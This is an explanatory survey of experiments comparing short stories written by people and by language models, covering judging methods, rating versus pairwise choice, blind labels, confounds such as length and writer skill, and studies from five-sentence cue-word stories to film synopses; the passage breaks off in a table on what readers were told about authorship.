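# Short stories by people and by language models: how length, genre, language, writer skill and instructions change what judges prefer

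## How people and language models are compared as story writers

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers and a few novelists have run experiments in which readers or critics compare short stories by language models with those by people. The results conflict. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) tabulates six earlier comparisons, in which the model came out ahead in two, roughly level in two and behind in two. The judges were untrained readers in the two comparisons the model won and literary experts in the two it lost. But the comparisons also differed in other ways. One used poems, and another used a language model as the judge. Each result also holds only for the model tested at the time,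 and most of those models are older than the ones in use in December 2026.

### The parts of an experiment

Every experiment comparing people and language models as story writers has a task, a human comparison group (the people whose stories are compared with the model's), a model with its prompt, a set of stories, some judges and a measure. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. The task was to write a titled story in German, "as entertaining as possible" and no more than 400 words long, about one of 100 given topics, such as a creative saleswoman. The human comparison group was 100 undergraduates, who wrote for course credit in a laboratory, with fifty minutes each and no internet. The model was ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, in September 2023. Its prompt was the same as the students' instructions, minus two sentences about time. Researchers call a request with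 no sample texts or detailed guidance a zero-shot prompt. This produced 200 stories. The judges were 380 people from an online recruitment site, who each read one story and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as enjoyment and absorption.

Small decisions at any of these points can change the result. Appel's team excluded ten of the students' texts, nine because they had no title and one because it was far too long, and recruited ten more students to replace them. All of ChatGPT's texts met the instructions. An experimenter may also ask the model for several stories and keep the best, or use the first one.

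The effort of the human writers matters at least as much. A student who writes for course credit in fifty minutes provides a different baseline from a novelist with a month, and neither alone represents the human level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that testers report how much time the human participants had, what tools they could use and what motivated them, since participants who make little effort produce a baseline that is too low.

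### Three ways to record a verdict

On a rating scale, a judge gives each story a number, such as 7 out of 10. In a ranking, the judge puts several stories in order without recording how far apart they are. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two stories and must pick the better one. Instead of a scale, some experimenters use a list of yes-or-no questions and count the yeses, which gives a score much like a rating.

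Different measures can give quite different results for the same opinions. For example, ten readers might score two stories out of 10 and also say which they prefer.

| Readers | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readers, each | 7 | 6 | A |
| Two readers, each | 3 | 6 | B |
| All ten | 6.2 on average | 6.0 on average | A, by 8 to 2 |

The stories have nearly equal average ratings, but readers choose A four to one. The results differ even though no reader changed their mind. The two readers who disliked A disliked it a good deal, and the strength of their dislike lowers A's average rating but doesn't affect the count of choices.

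A coarse scale can have a similar effect. If ten readers all rate both stories 4 out of 5 but slightly prefer A, the ratings tie, while A wins all ten direct comparisons. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of touch, found a clear order among the sensations when people compared them in pairs, but only a vague one from their ratings.

The choice of measure can also change which story comes out ahead. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) collected complete scores from 18 volunteers at an Italian public library for three stories, one by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two by ChatGPT-4o. One of the ChatGPT stories had the highest average, 7.42 out of 10, and seven readers put it first. The other averaged 7.33, but nine readers put it first. With so few readers, neither gap means much.

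Choosing between two stories is easier for a judge than rating each one. To rate consistently, a reader has to apply the same personal standard from the first story to the last, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) points out for conversations with chatbots, but choosing between two needs no such standard. Judges also seem to agree more when they choose. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a test of computer-generated gestures, agreement was higher for pairs than for ratings, and the two methods produced rankings that matched only moderately. Choices are good for separating close contenders, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), but they give only relative information, since a reader who thinks both stories are bad still has to pick one. Ratings can be turned into choices afterwards by counting the higher score as a win, as Marco and colleagues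 did for five datasets, dropping the ties, but choices cannot be turned back into the original ratings.

### Preferring a story and spotting the machine

Judging which story is better is different from judging which one a machine wrote, though reports of these experiments often treat the two as one question. A reader can enjoy a story while feeling sure that a machine wrote it. Sears and Weisberg tested the two separately in *Bot or not*. One group of readers rated stories for quality, while another guessed where the stories came from and did no better than chance.

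According to the review of earlier work in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), six experiments with 4,600 participants tested whether people could recognize machine-written descriptions of a person. They were right 50–52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The review also reports that training raised accuracy only to about 55% on text from GPT-3, a model from 2020. People who use language models every day for writing do much better. Readers of poems were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the machine's poems above the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

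Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, inferred from the below-chance score that readers could to some extent tell the two kinds of poem apart but attached the labels the wrong way round. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) offers a likely reason. Participants found the human text the more readable of a pair only about 30% of the time, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Guesses about authorship may therefore reflect which text readers prefer. In a related finding from Appel's team, the more strongly readers suspected that a machine had written a story, the less they believed that a professional had written it (a correlation of −0.43). The correlation does not show whether suspicion lowered their opinion of the story or a weak story raised their suspicion.

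### What the judges know, and how far they agree

Blind judging hides who or what wrote each text, because labels can change readers' judgments. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write a rival to each of thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine styles. They then asked 556 readers which passage better matched the intended style. Readers chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The texts were the same in all three conditions, so the labels alone account for the gap of nearly 14 points between true and swapped labels.

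Labels do not always affect how readers score stories. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers of short fiction gave average scores of 4.72 to stories labeled as human-written, 4.52 to stories labeled as AI-written and 4.37 to stories with no label, but these differences could be due to chance. Experimenters cannot know beforehand whether labels will affect scores, so blind judging is a simple precaution.

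Experimenters differ in how much they tell judges about AI. Some say that a machine wrote some of the texts without saying which, and others, including Appel's team, do not mention AI until the end. Judges may guess even when they are not told. One of Farrell's library readers, a university teacher of French who regularly checked students' work for AI, picked out both ChatGPT stories unprompted and gave them 5 and 7.

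Judges also differ in training. Lay readers have no professional training in literature and are often recruited through a website, while expert judges are critics, editors, writing teachers or trained writers. The distinction is rough. The judges in the data that Marco and colleagues pooled included business students, online pieceworkers, literature students and critics, and the literature students don't clearly belong to either group.

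Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, a number that shows how far they give the same verdicts beyond what chance would produce. Say two critics each read 100 stories and accept half of them. If they decided by tossing coins, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 75, that is halfway from 50 to the full 100, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they do no better than chance, and 1 means they agree every time. Kappa tends to be modest for fiction. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, cite a panel of experts whose kappa on fourteen yes-or-no questions about stories averaged 0.41, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 across the questions. Agreement also depends on the texts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts agreed more about very short Spanish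 stories by an established author than about those by a beginner.

When judges disagree, their average preference is harder to interpret. An even split between a human's story and a language model's could mean that the judges have little preference either way, or that two groups of them have strong and opposite preferences. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual verdicts.

### What changes from one experiment to the next

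Story length varies most visibly, from the 400 words of Appel's students to an average of 6,418 words for the human stories in *StoryScope* (2026). Genre, language and the skill of the human writers also vary, with writers ranging from undergraduates to Moravia. The instructions to the writers and the model range from a single sentence to long guidance with sample texts in the prompt (in-context prompting). Some researchers also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on chosen texts, such as one author's books.

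The instructions given to judges also matter. Professional translators who read Farrell's three stories looking for machine-written text noticed grammatical slips and traces of English in the ChatGPT texts. The library readers, who were asked only how much they liked each story, mentioned neither. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated readers compared imitations of known authors written by people and by models. When the models had only instructions and samples to work from, these readers found people and models about equal in fidelity to the author's style but preferred the models' passages for writing quality.

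When two of these things change together, nobody can tell which of them caused a difference in the results. Statisticians call this confounding. Imagine one experiment in which amateurs write stories of 300 words and 60% of readers choose the model's story instead, and another in which published novelists write 3,000 words and only 20% choose the model's. It is tempting to conclude that models cannot manage length. But the writers were better in the long experiment as well, and the two results fit either explanation:

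| Human writers and length | Did anyone run it? | Choose the model, if only skill matters | Choose the model, if only length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 300 words | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Amateurs, 3,000 words | No | 60% | 20% |
| Novelists, 300 words | No | 20% | 60% |
| Novelists, 3,000 words | Yes | 20% | 20% |

Only the two missing experiments could distinguish between them. The real literature has a similar confound. In the table Marco and colleagues compiled, both comparisons with expert judges also used professional writers, so writer skill and judge training increase together.

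Story length can confound a comparison even within one experiment. Appel's students and ChatGPT had the same length limit, but the students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318. Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing, though when the team tested whether length was the reason, it did not appear to be. *StoryScope*, a study of how to tell human from machine fiction, addressed the problem by repeating its test on 2,754 stories, half human and half AI, with nearly equal median lengths.

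### A thousand readers and three stories

A study with many readers but few stories can measure those stories precisely and still be wrong about the model's stories in general. Suppose a model's stories would average 6.2 out of 10 if readers could score all of them, and comparable stories by people average 6.5. The averages of the model's individual stories vary around 6.2 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 1 point. A researcher happens to pick three stories whose averages are 7.4, 6.9 and 6.4, and a thousand people read all three. Individual readers' scores vary around a story's average by about 2 points, but with a thousand readers the researcher knows each average to within about 0.12. The three stories together average 6.9, and the researcher reports that they beat the human average of 6.5. This is true of the three stories, but the model's stories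 in general average 0.3 points below people's.

The standard error of the overall average, which is its typical distance from the truth, is √(*s*²/*m* + *r*²/*N*), where *s* is the scatter between stories, *r* is the scatter between readers of one story, *m* is the number of stories and *N* is the number of readings. This ignores the fact that some readers mark harder than others. Three stories and 3,000 readings give a standard error of 0.58, nearly all of it from the first term. Ten times as many readers would leave it at 0.58. If the same thousand people each read three stories from a pool of a hundred, it would fall to 0.11.

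*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) examined this mistake in brain-scanning research, where volunteers often look at only a few faces or words. The study simulated experiments in which the items varied moderately, and compared the usual analysis with one that allowed for this variation. The corrected effect was 17% smaller on average with 16 participants and 64 items, and 67% smaller with 64 participants and 16 items. Adding participants without adding items made the overstatement worse.

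Experiments on stories fall at both ends of this range. Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 readers for six stories in the published version of their study, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Appel's team had 380 readers for 200 stories, or about two readers per story. That is far too few to judge any single story, but a much better basis for comparing the students' stories with GPT-3.5's as groups.

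## Five-sentence stories by sixty people and sixty models

In a quick test of creative storytelling, psychologists give a person three words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*, and ask for a story of about five sentences that uses all three. Several raters then score the story for creativity. In *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, a 2023 paper by Johnson and colleagues, 179 American undergraduates wrote stories from those three words. The stories averaged 60 words, and the longest had 104. Writers usually work fast, and those who wrote the 1,029 stories analyzed in *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026) had four minutes for each one.

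Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave this cue-word task to 60 people and 60 language models. They used four sets of words from Johnson's work. The words are related in two sets (*stamp, letter, send* and *petrol, diesel, pump*) and unrelated in the other two (*gloom, payment, exist* and *organ, empire, comply*). People and models got the same instructions to write a novel story of at most five sentences that used the words in unconventional ways. The instructions also named and ruled out the obvious plot for each set, such as stamping a letter and sending it for *stamp, letter, send*.

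### Sixty writers on each side

The human writers were British residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They spoke fluent English, had finished secondary school and were 39 years old on average. The team removed one for not following the instructions. The team did not choose them for their writing skill, so the "human" stories in this study are by ordinary literate adults.

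The models were all instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests, and they varied in size, design and training data. Each received a zero-shot prompt and wrote one story for each set of words. Orwig, Schacter and two colleagues had earlier compared people with GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same task, an experiment that Orwig and Schacter describe for general readers in *Let Me Tell You a Story*. In that experiment, lay readers saw no significant difference in creativity. But all the variety in the machine stories came from changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Ismayilzada's team doubted that one model at several temperatures could stand in for a population of writers, so it used many models.

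Sixty models are a better sample than a few, but a small model's story counts as much as a large one's. The results therefore describe the average model available by early 2025 and may understate how well the best models do.

The team collected 480 stories and dropped those with fewer than three sentences or more than seven. That left 431 stories, 208 by people and 223 by models. Some exceed the five-sentence limit by a sentence or two.

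### Three kinds of judge

Every judge scored stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. The agreement figures in the table are intraclass correlations, which measure how closely judges' numerical ratings match, roughly as kappa does for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Judges | Who they were | Stories rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
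| Research assistants | Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience | 431 | 0.62–0.90 |
| Lay readers | 96 people from Prolific, five to a story | 273 | 0.43–0.71 |
| Model judges | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 431 | 0.86–0.94, but 0.43 on authorship |

The lay readers and the model judges rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's. The two research assistants did not, and their ratings broadly followed a set of automatic measures on which the people did better.

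The research assistants were also the best at identifying the models' stories, with about 94% accuracy, compared with 71% to 81% for the lay readers and the model judges. All of these figures are far above the near-chance results common in other experiments, probably in part because the models repeat phrases. "In the heart of the" occurs 33 times in their stories and "in the heart of a" another 20 times, while no five-word phrase occurs more than twice in the people's stories. A research assistant who read all 431 stories had many more chances to notice this than a lay reader, who saw about 14.

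This accuracy is a problem for the expert ratings. Nobody told the research assistants which stories came from machines, but they nearly always knew, so the judging wasn't really blind. Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style* showed that a label alone can shift readers' choices by many points, and a confident guess may have a similar effect. But the lay readers also guessed right most of the time and still gave the models' stories higher scores.

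The study also had just two judges, both psychology students, who fit the usual idea of a literary expert only loosely. They agreed well with each other, so a third person with the same background would probably have given similar scores, but editors or critics might not have.

### Measuring novelty and surprise by computer

The automatic measures are based on semantic distance. A program turns a word or a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is close to 0 for near-synonyms and larger for unrelated words.

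For novelty, the program finds the average distance *D* between the main words of a story and compares it with the same average for all the stories together:

novelty = 2 × |*D*(story) − *D*(all stories)|

If the average distance across all the stories is 0.60, a story whose words lie 0.62 apart and one whose words lie 0.58 apart both have a novelty of 0.04, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. A story with an unusually narrow vocabulary can therefore count as novel, though most readers would not call it that.

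To score surprise, the program calculates *D* for each sentence and doubles the average change from one sentence to the next. If a story's five sentences have values of 0.60, 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.70, the average change is 0.10 and the surprise score is 0.20. The score is higher for stories that move between plain sentences and sentences full of unrelated words. A plot twist may leave the score unchanged if the sentence that delivers it has the same mix of words as the one before.

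The team measured diversity by the share of words and short phrases that are not repeats, and by the average distance between a story and all the others from the same three words. *CreativityPrism* (2025), which reuses the cue-word task to test models, counts only single words and pairs for the first measure, because stories this short hardly ever repeat a longer phrase.

This second kind of measure has some support from human judgments. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) tested a similar measure on answers to science puzzles. Three people sorted batches of twenty answers into groups that expressed the same idea. They found 7.5 groups on average among people's answers and 1.8 among those of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Across ten batches, their counts had a correlation of 0.98 with the automatic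 measure.

In Ismayilzada's study, people's stories scored higher than the models' on novelty, surprise and diversity. The models' stories scored higher on complexity, which the team measured with features such as the number of different words, word and sentence length, and how deeply phrases nest. I trust the diversity result most because the formulas for novelty and surprise have problems.

 The people's stories differed more from one another, even though the other side consisted of sixty separate models.

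Diversity also helps to explain why lay readers and the automatic measures disagreed. It is a property of a whole collection, and a reader who sees only a handful of stories has little chance of noticing that one about an old man's last stamp, for example, resembles many others.

### Do lay readers reward longer sentences?

Ismayilzada's team also checked which automatic measures correlated with high ratings. Scores from lay readers and model judges rose with linguistic complexity, including word count, while the research assistants' scores correlated with the complexity of the meaning. A five-sentence limit doesn't cap the number of words, so writers can fit in more detail by writing longer sentences, and the lay readers may have been rewarding that detail.

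Two later experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In one, the closest to a replication, Nguyen's team used the same four sets of words and asked for stories of three to five sentences. About 200 people from Prolific wrote one story each, and Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, wrote another 200. The team instructed the model to avoid overly complex sentences, but lay readers still rated its stories higher on average. The score combined whether a story was usable with whether its creativity was low, medium or high. Nearly every story had only one rating, and there were no expert judges.

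The other study, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used slightly longer stories, mostly between 100 and 250 words. Six people took turns planning, writing, reviewing and revising each human story, and six separate calls to GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did the same for each machine story. Four American lay readers rated each story for creativity, and the machine stories scored 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human ones. Longer stories tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and the gap remained after the team adjusted for length. However, six strangers working in turn is an unusual way to write a story, and it may have lowered the human scores.

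Li's team also took more care than most to keep AI out of the human stories. They blocked pasting, recorded typing and asked the writers whether they had used AI. They discarded 40 of 467 stories because the text looked imported or AI-assisted, or built on a text that did. Any experiment that recruits its human writers online risks including AI text, which, if undetected, would make the human and model stories look more alike than they are.

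### Variety depends on the task and the prompt

In both of these later experiments, the model's stories were more alike than the people's. On Li's measure of variety, where 0 means identical stories, the human stories scored 0.53 and the machine stories 0.19. Nguyen's team closed much of the gap by changing the prompt. Telling the model to write from the point of view of a randomly chosen character, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington, raised the variety of its stories by an amount equal to 31% of the variety among people's. Using five models instead of one added another 15%. The sameness that Ismayilzada's team found therefore came partly from giving every model the same bare prompt.

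People's stories are not always more varied, either. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, started from a story of about fifty words, in which a man named John thinks he has lost his key and finds that his cat has it. Over 25 rounds, people or copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked a neighbor's version and elaborated on it. Lay readers who did not know the source gave the GPT-4o stories 3.57 out of 5 for creativity and the people's stories 2.48. The people's stories were less varied because the writers stayed close to John, his cat and his key, while GPT-4o moved toward dreams and the cosmos. The instruction was to elaborate creatively on the story, and it's debatable whether dropping most of it does that better.

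Shiiku and colleagues argued that a simple task designed to bring out differences between people is easy for a language model, and so a poor test of whether the model is creative. Researchers still give models the cue-word task. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a model judge gives a creativity score of 1 to 5 to stories that a model writes from three cue words, and is told to ignore grammar and spelling.

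### How much five sentences can hold

Sixty words leave little room for a plot. A writer can set up a situation and change it once, but can't develop a character or build a theme, which is where a skilled novelist would be most likely to stand out. A model can therefore do most of what the task allows with fluent sentences and one neat twist.

Skilled writers can do more than that with very short fiction. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* reprints a complete story by the Mexican writer Edmundo Valadés: "Those crazy sirens that howl touring the city in search of Ulysses." It works because the reader knows the *Odyssey* and supplies the rest. Even people find it hard to please experts with stories like this. In the same study, five literary scholars read six microfictions by people, two of them by an established author, and were asked whether they would like to read more texts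 of the kind. No story averaged above 3 out of 5. These scores can't be compared with those for stories by ChatGPT-3.5 and a smaller model, which a separate group of book club readers judged.

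## Set tasks given to students and ordinary writers

A few hundred words give a writer room for a scene, a voice and some dialogue, which a five-sentence story hardly allows. Two experiments with models from 2023 used stories of about that length. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, asked creative writing students and twelve models for a comic story about a duel, in English. Appel and colleagues asked undergraduates and ChatGPT for entertaining stories in German. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024), in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, used film synopses, which are much shorter, and compared synopses invented by a small model with published synopses of real films.

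The human writers were students or unnamed people who wrote synopses for Wikipedia and film databases. The best models matched or outperformed these writers on most measures, and all the models are now obsolete.

| | Comic duel | Entertaining story | Film synopsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Appel and colleagues | Marco and colleagues |
| Language | English | German | English |
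| Average length | Models 379 words | Students 406 words, ChatGPT 318 | 78–79 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Human writers | 5 creative writing students | 100 undergraduates | Writers of published synopses |
| Models | 12, including GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | BART-large, fine-tuned |
| Judges | 10 creative writing students | 380 lay readers | 68 business students |
| Main result | GPT-4 80, students 70 out of 100 | Equal enjoyment, students' stories more absorbing | Model 2.11, people 1.85 out of 4 |

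### A duel with a pterodactyl

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams asked for an epic in which Ignatius J. Reilly fights a pterodactyl one on one, told the way the novelist John Kennedy Toole would have told it. Reilly is the fat, pompous and flatulent hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*.

They chose an odd prompt because a model may have been trained on many stories like those an ordinary prompt asks for, in which case nobody can tell whether it is composing or adapting. They invented the scene for the experiment and put nothing about it online until the models had answered. Reilly appears in only one book and seems to have attracted no fan fiction, and Toole left little other work, so a model had little to copy. The prompt also calls for humor, which models were known to do badly, and leaves the setting, weapons and outcome open.

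The two researchers tested all twelve instruction-tuned models they could find and run by April 20, 2023. Five were commercial: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, Claude 1.2, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. The other seven were open-source models such as Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna. Each model wrote five stories from the same zero-shot prompt. Bing Chat needed more than 100 attempts because its content filter kept deleting stories before they were finished. The models' stories ran from 23 to 1,223 words.

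Five honors and postgraduate creative writing students each wrote one story after studying Toole's style. The researchers suggested a length of 250 to 1,200 words, told the students not to use language models and did not show them the models' stories.

Ten judges with the same kind of training then scored the 65 stories. Two judges read each story. Each judge read thirteen stories, one by each model and one by a student, so a lenient judge would not give any one model an advantage. The judges knew that some stories came from machines but not which ones. They gave each story up to 10 points for each of ten qualities, five general and five specific to the prompt. The table shows the averages for the students and the four best models.

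| Quality | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 1.2 | Bing Chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability as a whole | 7.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Narrative elements (imagery, dialogue, character) | 7.8 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Spelling, grammar and layout | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Plot logic | 7.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Creativity and originality | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
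| Toole's style | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Epic genre | 4.9 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| The combat itself | 6.3 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| The two characters | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Dark humor | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Total out of 100 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 scored highest on eight of the ten qualities. The students led on originality and came a close second to Claude on humor. The open-source models scored lower, from 60.0 for Koala to 32.1 for Alpaca.

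More than half of GPT-4's ten-point lead over the students comes from two criteria, the epic genre and the combat. Without them GPT-4 would lead by 63.6 to 58.9 out of 80. In the best student story, a "Terry-dactyl" challenges Reilly by letter and the two trade puns in his basement, keeping score in chalk, until the creature explodes. The two judges gave it 8 and 10 for originality but only 5 and 6 for the epic genre. GPT-4's best story is a conventional battle that Reilly wins with an umbrella. The prompt asked for an epic, so the judges had good reason to mark the students down, but GPT-4's lead partly reflects how literally each writer took the instructions.

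Each model also received only ten ratings. On total scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the students and any of the top six models. When they instead counted each of the ten quality scores as a separate observation, giving 100 per model, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the students (*p* = 0.0003). But a judge who enjoys a story tends to give it higher scores on every quality, so the ten scores are not independent, and the test on total scores is more reliable.

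Agreement between judges was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.48, which is fairly good for fiction, but individual scores could still differ widely. Claude's best story received a 2 for the epic genre from one judge and a 9 from the other. Two of Bing Chat's stories open with almost the same sentence, in which Reilly strolls through Audubon Park with a hot dog, admiring statues of Confederate heroes. One ranked second of the 65 stories and the other 33rd. The stories diverge later, but some of the gap in rank may be because different pairs of judges read them.

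The human stories may also have been easier to recognize than intended. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams thank ten volunteers by name for the writing and grading together, which suggests that the five writers were among the ten judges.

### Humor and originality

Humor was the hardest quality, with an average of 3.4 across the students and all the models. The students, Claude, Bing Chat and GPT-4 each averaged between 6.0 and 6.5, while no other model got above 3.4. GPT-3.5's low score fits an earlier finding, cited by the researchers, that ChatGPT on that model could not reliably write original jokes. The researchers suggest that a grasp of humor may emerge as models get larger.

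The order within the top group means little. Judges disagreed so much about the students' humor (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) that the average of ten ratings is uncertain by about a point either way, and the group's averages are all within half a point of each other. The judges were also scoring the dark comic tone typical of Toole, which a story can have without making anyone laugh.

The students' lead over GPT-4 on originality, 8.0 to 7.6, could also easily be chance, but their lead over the nine lower-ranked models was statistically significant. The judges scored originality one story at a time, so a model loses no points for repeating itself across stories, as Bing Chat did with two stories about a walk in the park.

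Later work on humor has mostly used single jokes. In the Japanese game Oogiri, players give funny answers to a topic. One topic is to tear a coupon to pieces and say one line. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared models' answers with people's and found that the models fell short of the best human answers mainly on empathy, meaning how well an answer reflects experiences that people share. Of the qualities people rated, empathy was most closely related to how funny they found an answer overall.

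Even so, people agree very little about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ratings from two judges per story, as in the pterodactyl experiment, are therefore weak evidence that a model is as funny as a student.

### German stories and the missing "I"

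Appel's team required readers to show that they understood German, the language of all 200 stories. The study used 100 topics instead of one, so the results don't depend on how well a single odd scene suits a model.

Readers gave both sets of stories nearly the same scores on three of the four main measures. On the seven-point scales, the students' stories scored 3.99 for novelty and ChatGPT's 4.08. For enjoyment the scores were 4.89 and 4.94, and for appreciation, which covers whether a story was moving or thought-provoking, both averaged 3.59. The students' stories scored higher on absorption (psychologists call it narrative transportation), which is how far a reader's attention, imagination and feelings are caught up in the story. They averaged 4.90 and ChatGPT's 4.65, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042), and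 testing four measures made a chance finding more likely.

The team had planned in advance to check whether the stories' wording could explain such a gap. A program counted the share of each story's words in certain categories. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the students' words and 8.9% of ChatGPT's. The contrast was sharpest for first-person pronouns ("I", "me", "my"), at 2.8% against 0.2%. ChatGPT almost never wrote as a character telling their own story. It also used more positive emotion words, 5.5% against 3.6%.

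The team then ran a mediation analysis, which splits a difference into a part that runs through some third quantity and a part that doesn't. The first step measured how many fewer pronouns the readers of ChatGPT's stories encountered, which was 2.55 percentage points. The second measured how much absorption rose with each extra percentage point of pronouns, among readers of the same kind of story, which was 0.07. Multiplying the two gives the part that runs through pronouns:

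−2.55 × 0.07 ≈ −0.18

Pronouns account for roughly 70% of the total gap of −0.25, and the remaining −0.07 could be chance. Story length, positive emotion words, and words about space, time and movement did not explain the gap.

This does not prove that pronouns cause absorption. The team assigned readers to stories at random, but nobody varied the pronouns while keeping the rest of a story the same. A story full of "I" usually has a narrator with opinions and worries, and readers may respond to that closeness rather than to the pronouns themselves. One direct test would be to add a sentence to the prompt asking for first-person stories and see whether the gap closes. If it did, the students' advantage would come more from how GPT-3.5 writes by default than from a limit on what it can write.

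Appel's team had also expected readers' reactions to vary more for the students' stories than for ChatGPT's, since some students write much better than others, but they varied just as much for both. This need not contradict the narrow range of machine stories in the five-sentence experiments. Each reader here saw only one story, so the spread of scores reflects differences between readers as well as between stories. The students all came from one degree program. Hobby writers, such as the Reddit users whose stories appear in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), would be a more mixed group, and they write for pleasure.

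Readers could not reliably tell which stories were ChatGPT's, except for those who had used chatbots heavily in the past year. These readers suspected AI more when the story was by ChatGPT, by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

### Film synopses from a title

Marco and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large, a small language model from 2019, to write a film synopsis from a title, using about 42,000 titles and synopses. They then picked 60 films it had not been trained on, each with fewer than 1,000 votes on IMDb so that readers were unlikely to know them. Each title had two synopses of similar length, the published one and one that BART wrote.

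Sixty-eight volunteers from an international master's program in management each read 60 synopses, half of them written by BART, and never saw both versions for the same title. They rated each synopsis from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely") on six qualities.

In the main experiment, BART's synopses scored higher than the published, human-written ones on five of the six qualities rated: grammar (3.04 to 2.49), making sense, fitting the title, giving information about the film and making the reader want to see it. The published synopses scored higher on creativity, 1.46 to 1.41, but that difference could be chance. Both sets scored closer to "a little" than to "enough" on creativity and on making the reader want to see the film.

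BART's synopses received more of the highest marks than people's did, so its advantage did not come only from avoiding very bad synopses, as Marco and colleagues had suspected it might. Its scores were also less spread out.

However, the people and BART had different tasks. The people summarized real films, whose plots often have little to do with their titles, while BART had only the title, so its synopsis was bound to match. This explains at least part of BART's lead on fitting the title, 2.31 to 1.88. The people also wrote to inform. The published synopsis of *An Autumn in London* lists which actor plays which character, which is useful on Wikipedia but does little for someone judging an imaginary film. The films were also rated slightly lower than those in the training set, averaging 5.7 on IMDb against 6.2. The result is better evidence of what readers like in a synopsis than of who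 can invent a better story.

Readers' idea of creativity was also vague. The team did not define it for them, and afterward asked what had influenced their scores. Of the 68 readers, 21 mentioned style and fluency, 21 mentioned originality or predictability, and 22 did not answer. Creativity scores correlated with how well a synopsis fitted its title (0.69), but only weakly with whether people wanted to see the film (0.25).

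### What readers were told

The 68 readers were in three groups, and the team told each group something different about who had written the synopses.

| What readers were told | Readers | Overall: BART / people | Want to see the film: BART / people | Creativity: BART / people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some are by people and some by a computer | 21 | 2.11 / 1.85 | 1.44 / 1.22 | 1.41 / 1.46 |
| The true author of each one | 20 | 1.98 / 1.88 | 1.37 / 1.39 | 1.46 / 1.53 |
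| All are by AI (false) | 27 | 2.15 / 1.93 | 1.68 / 1.54 | 1.72 / 1.76 |

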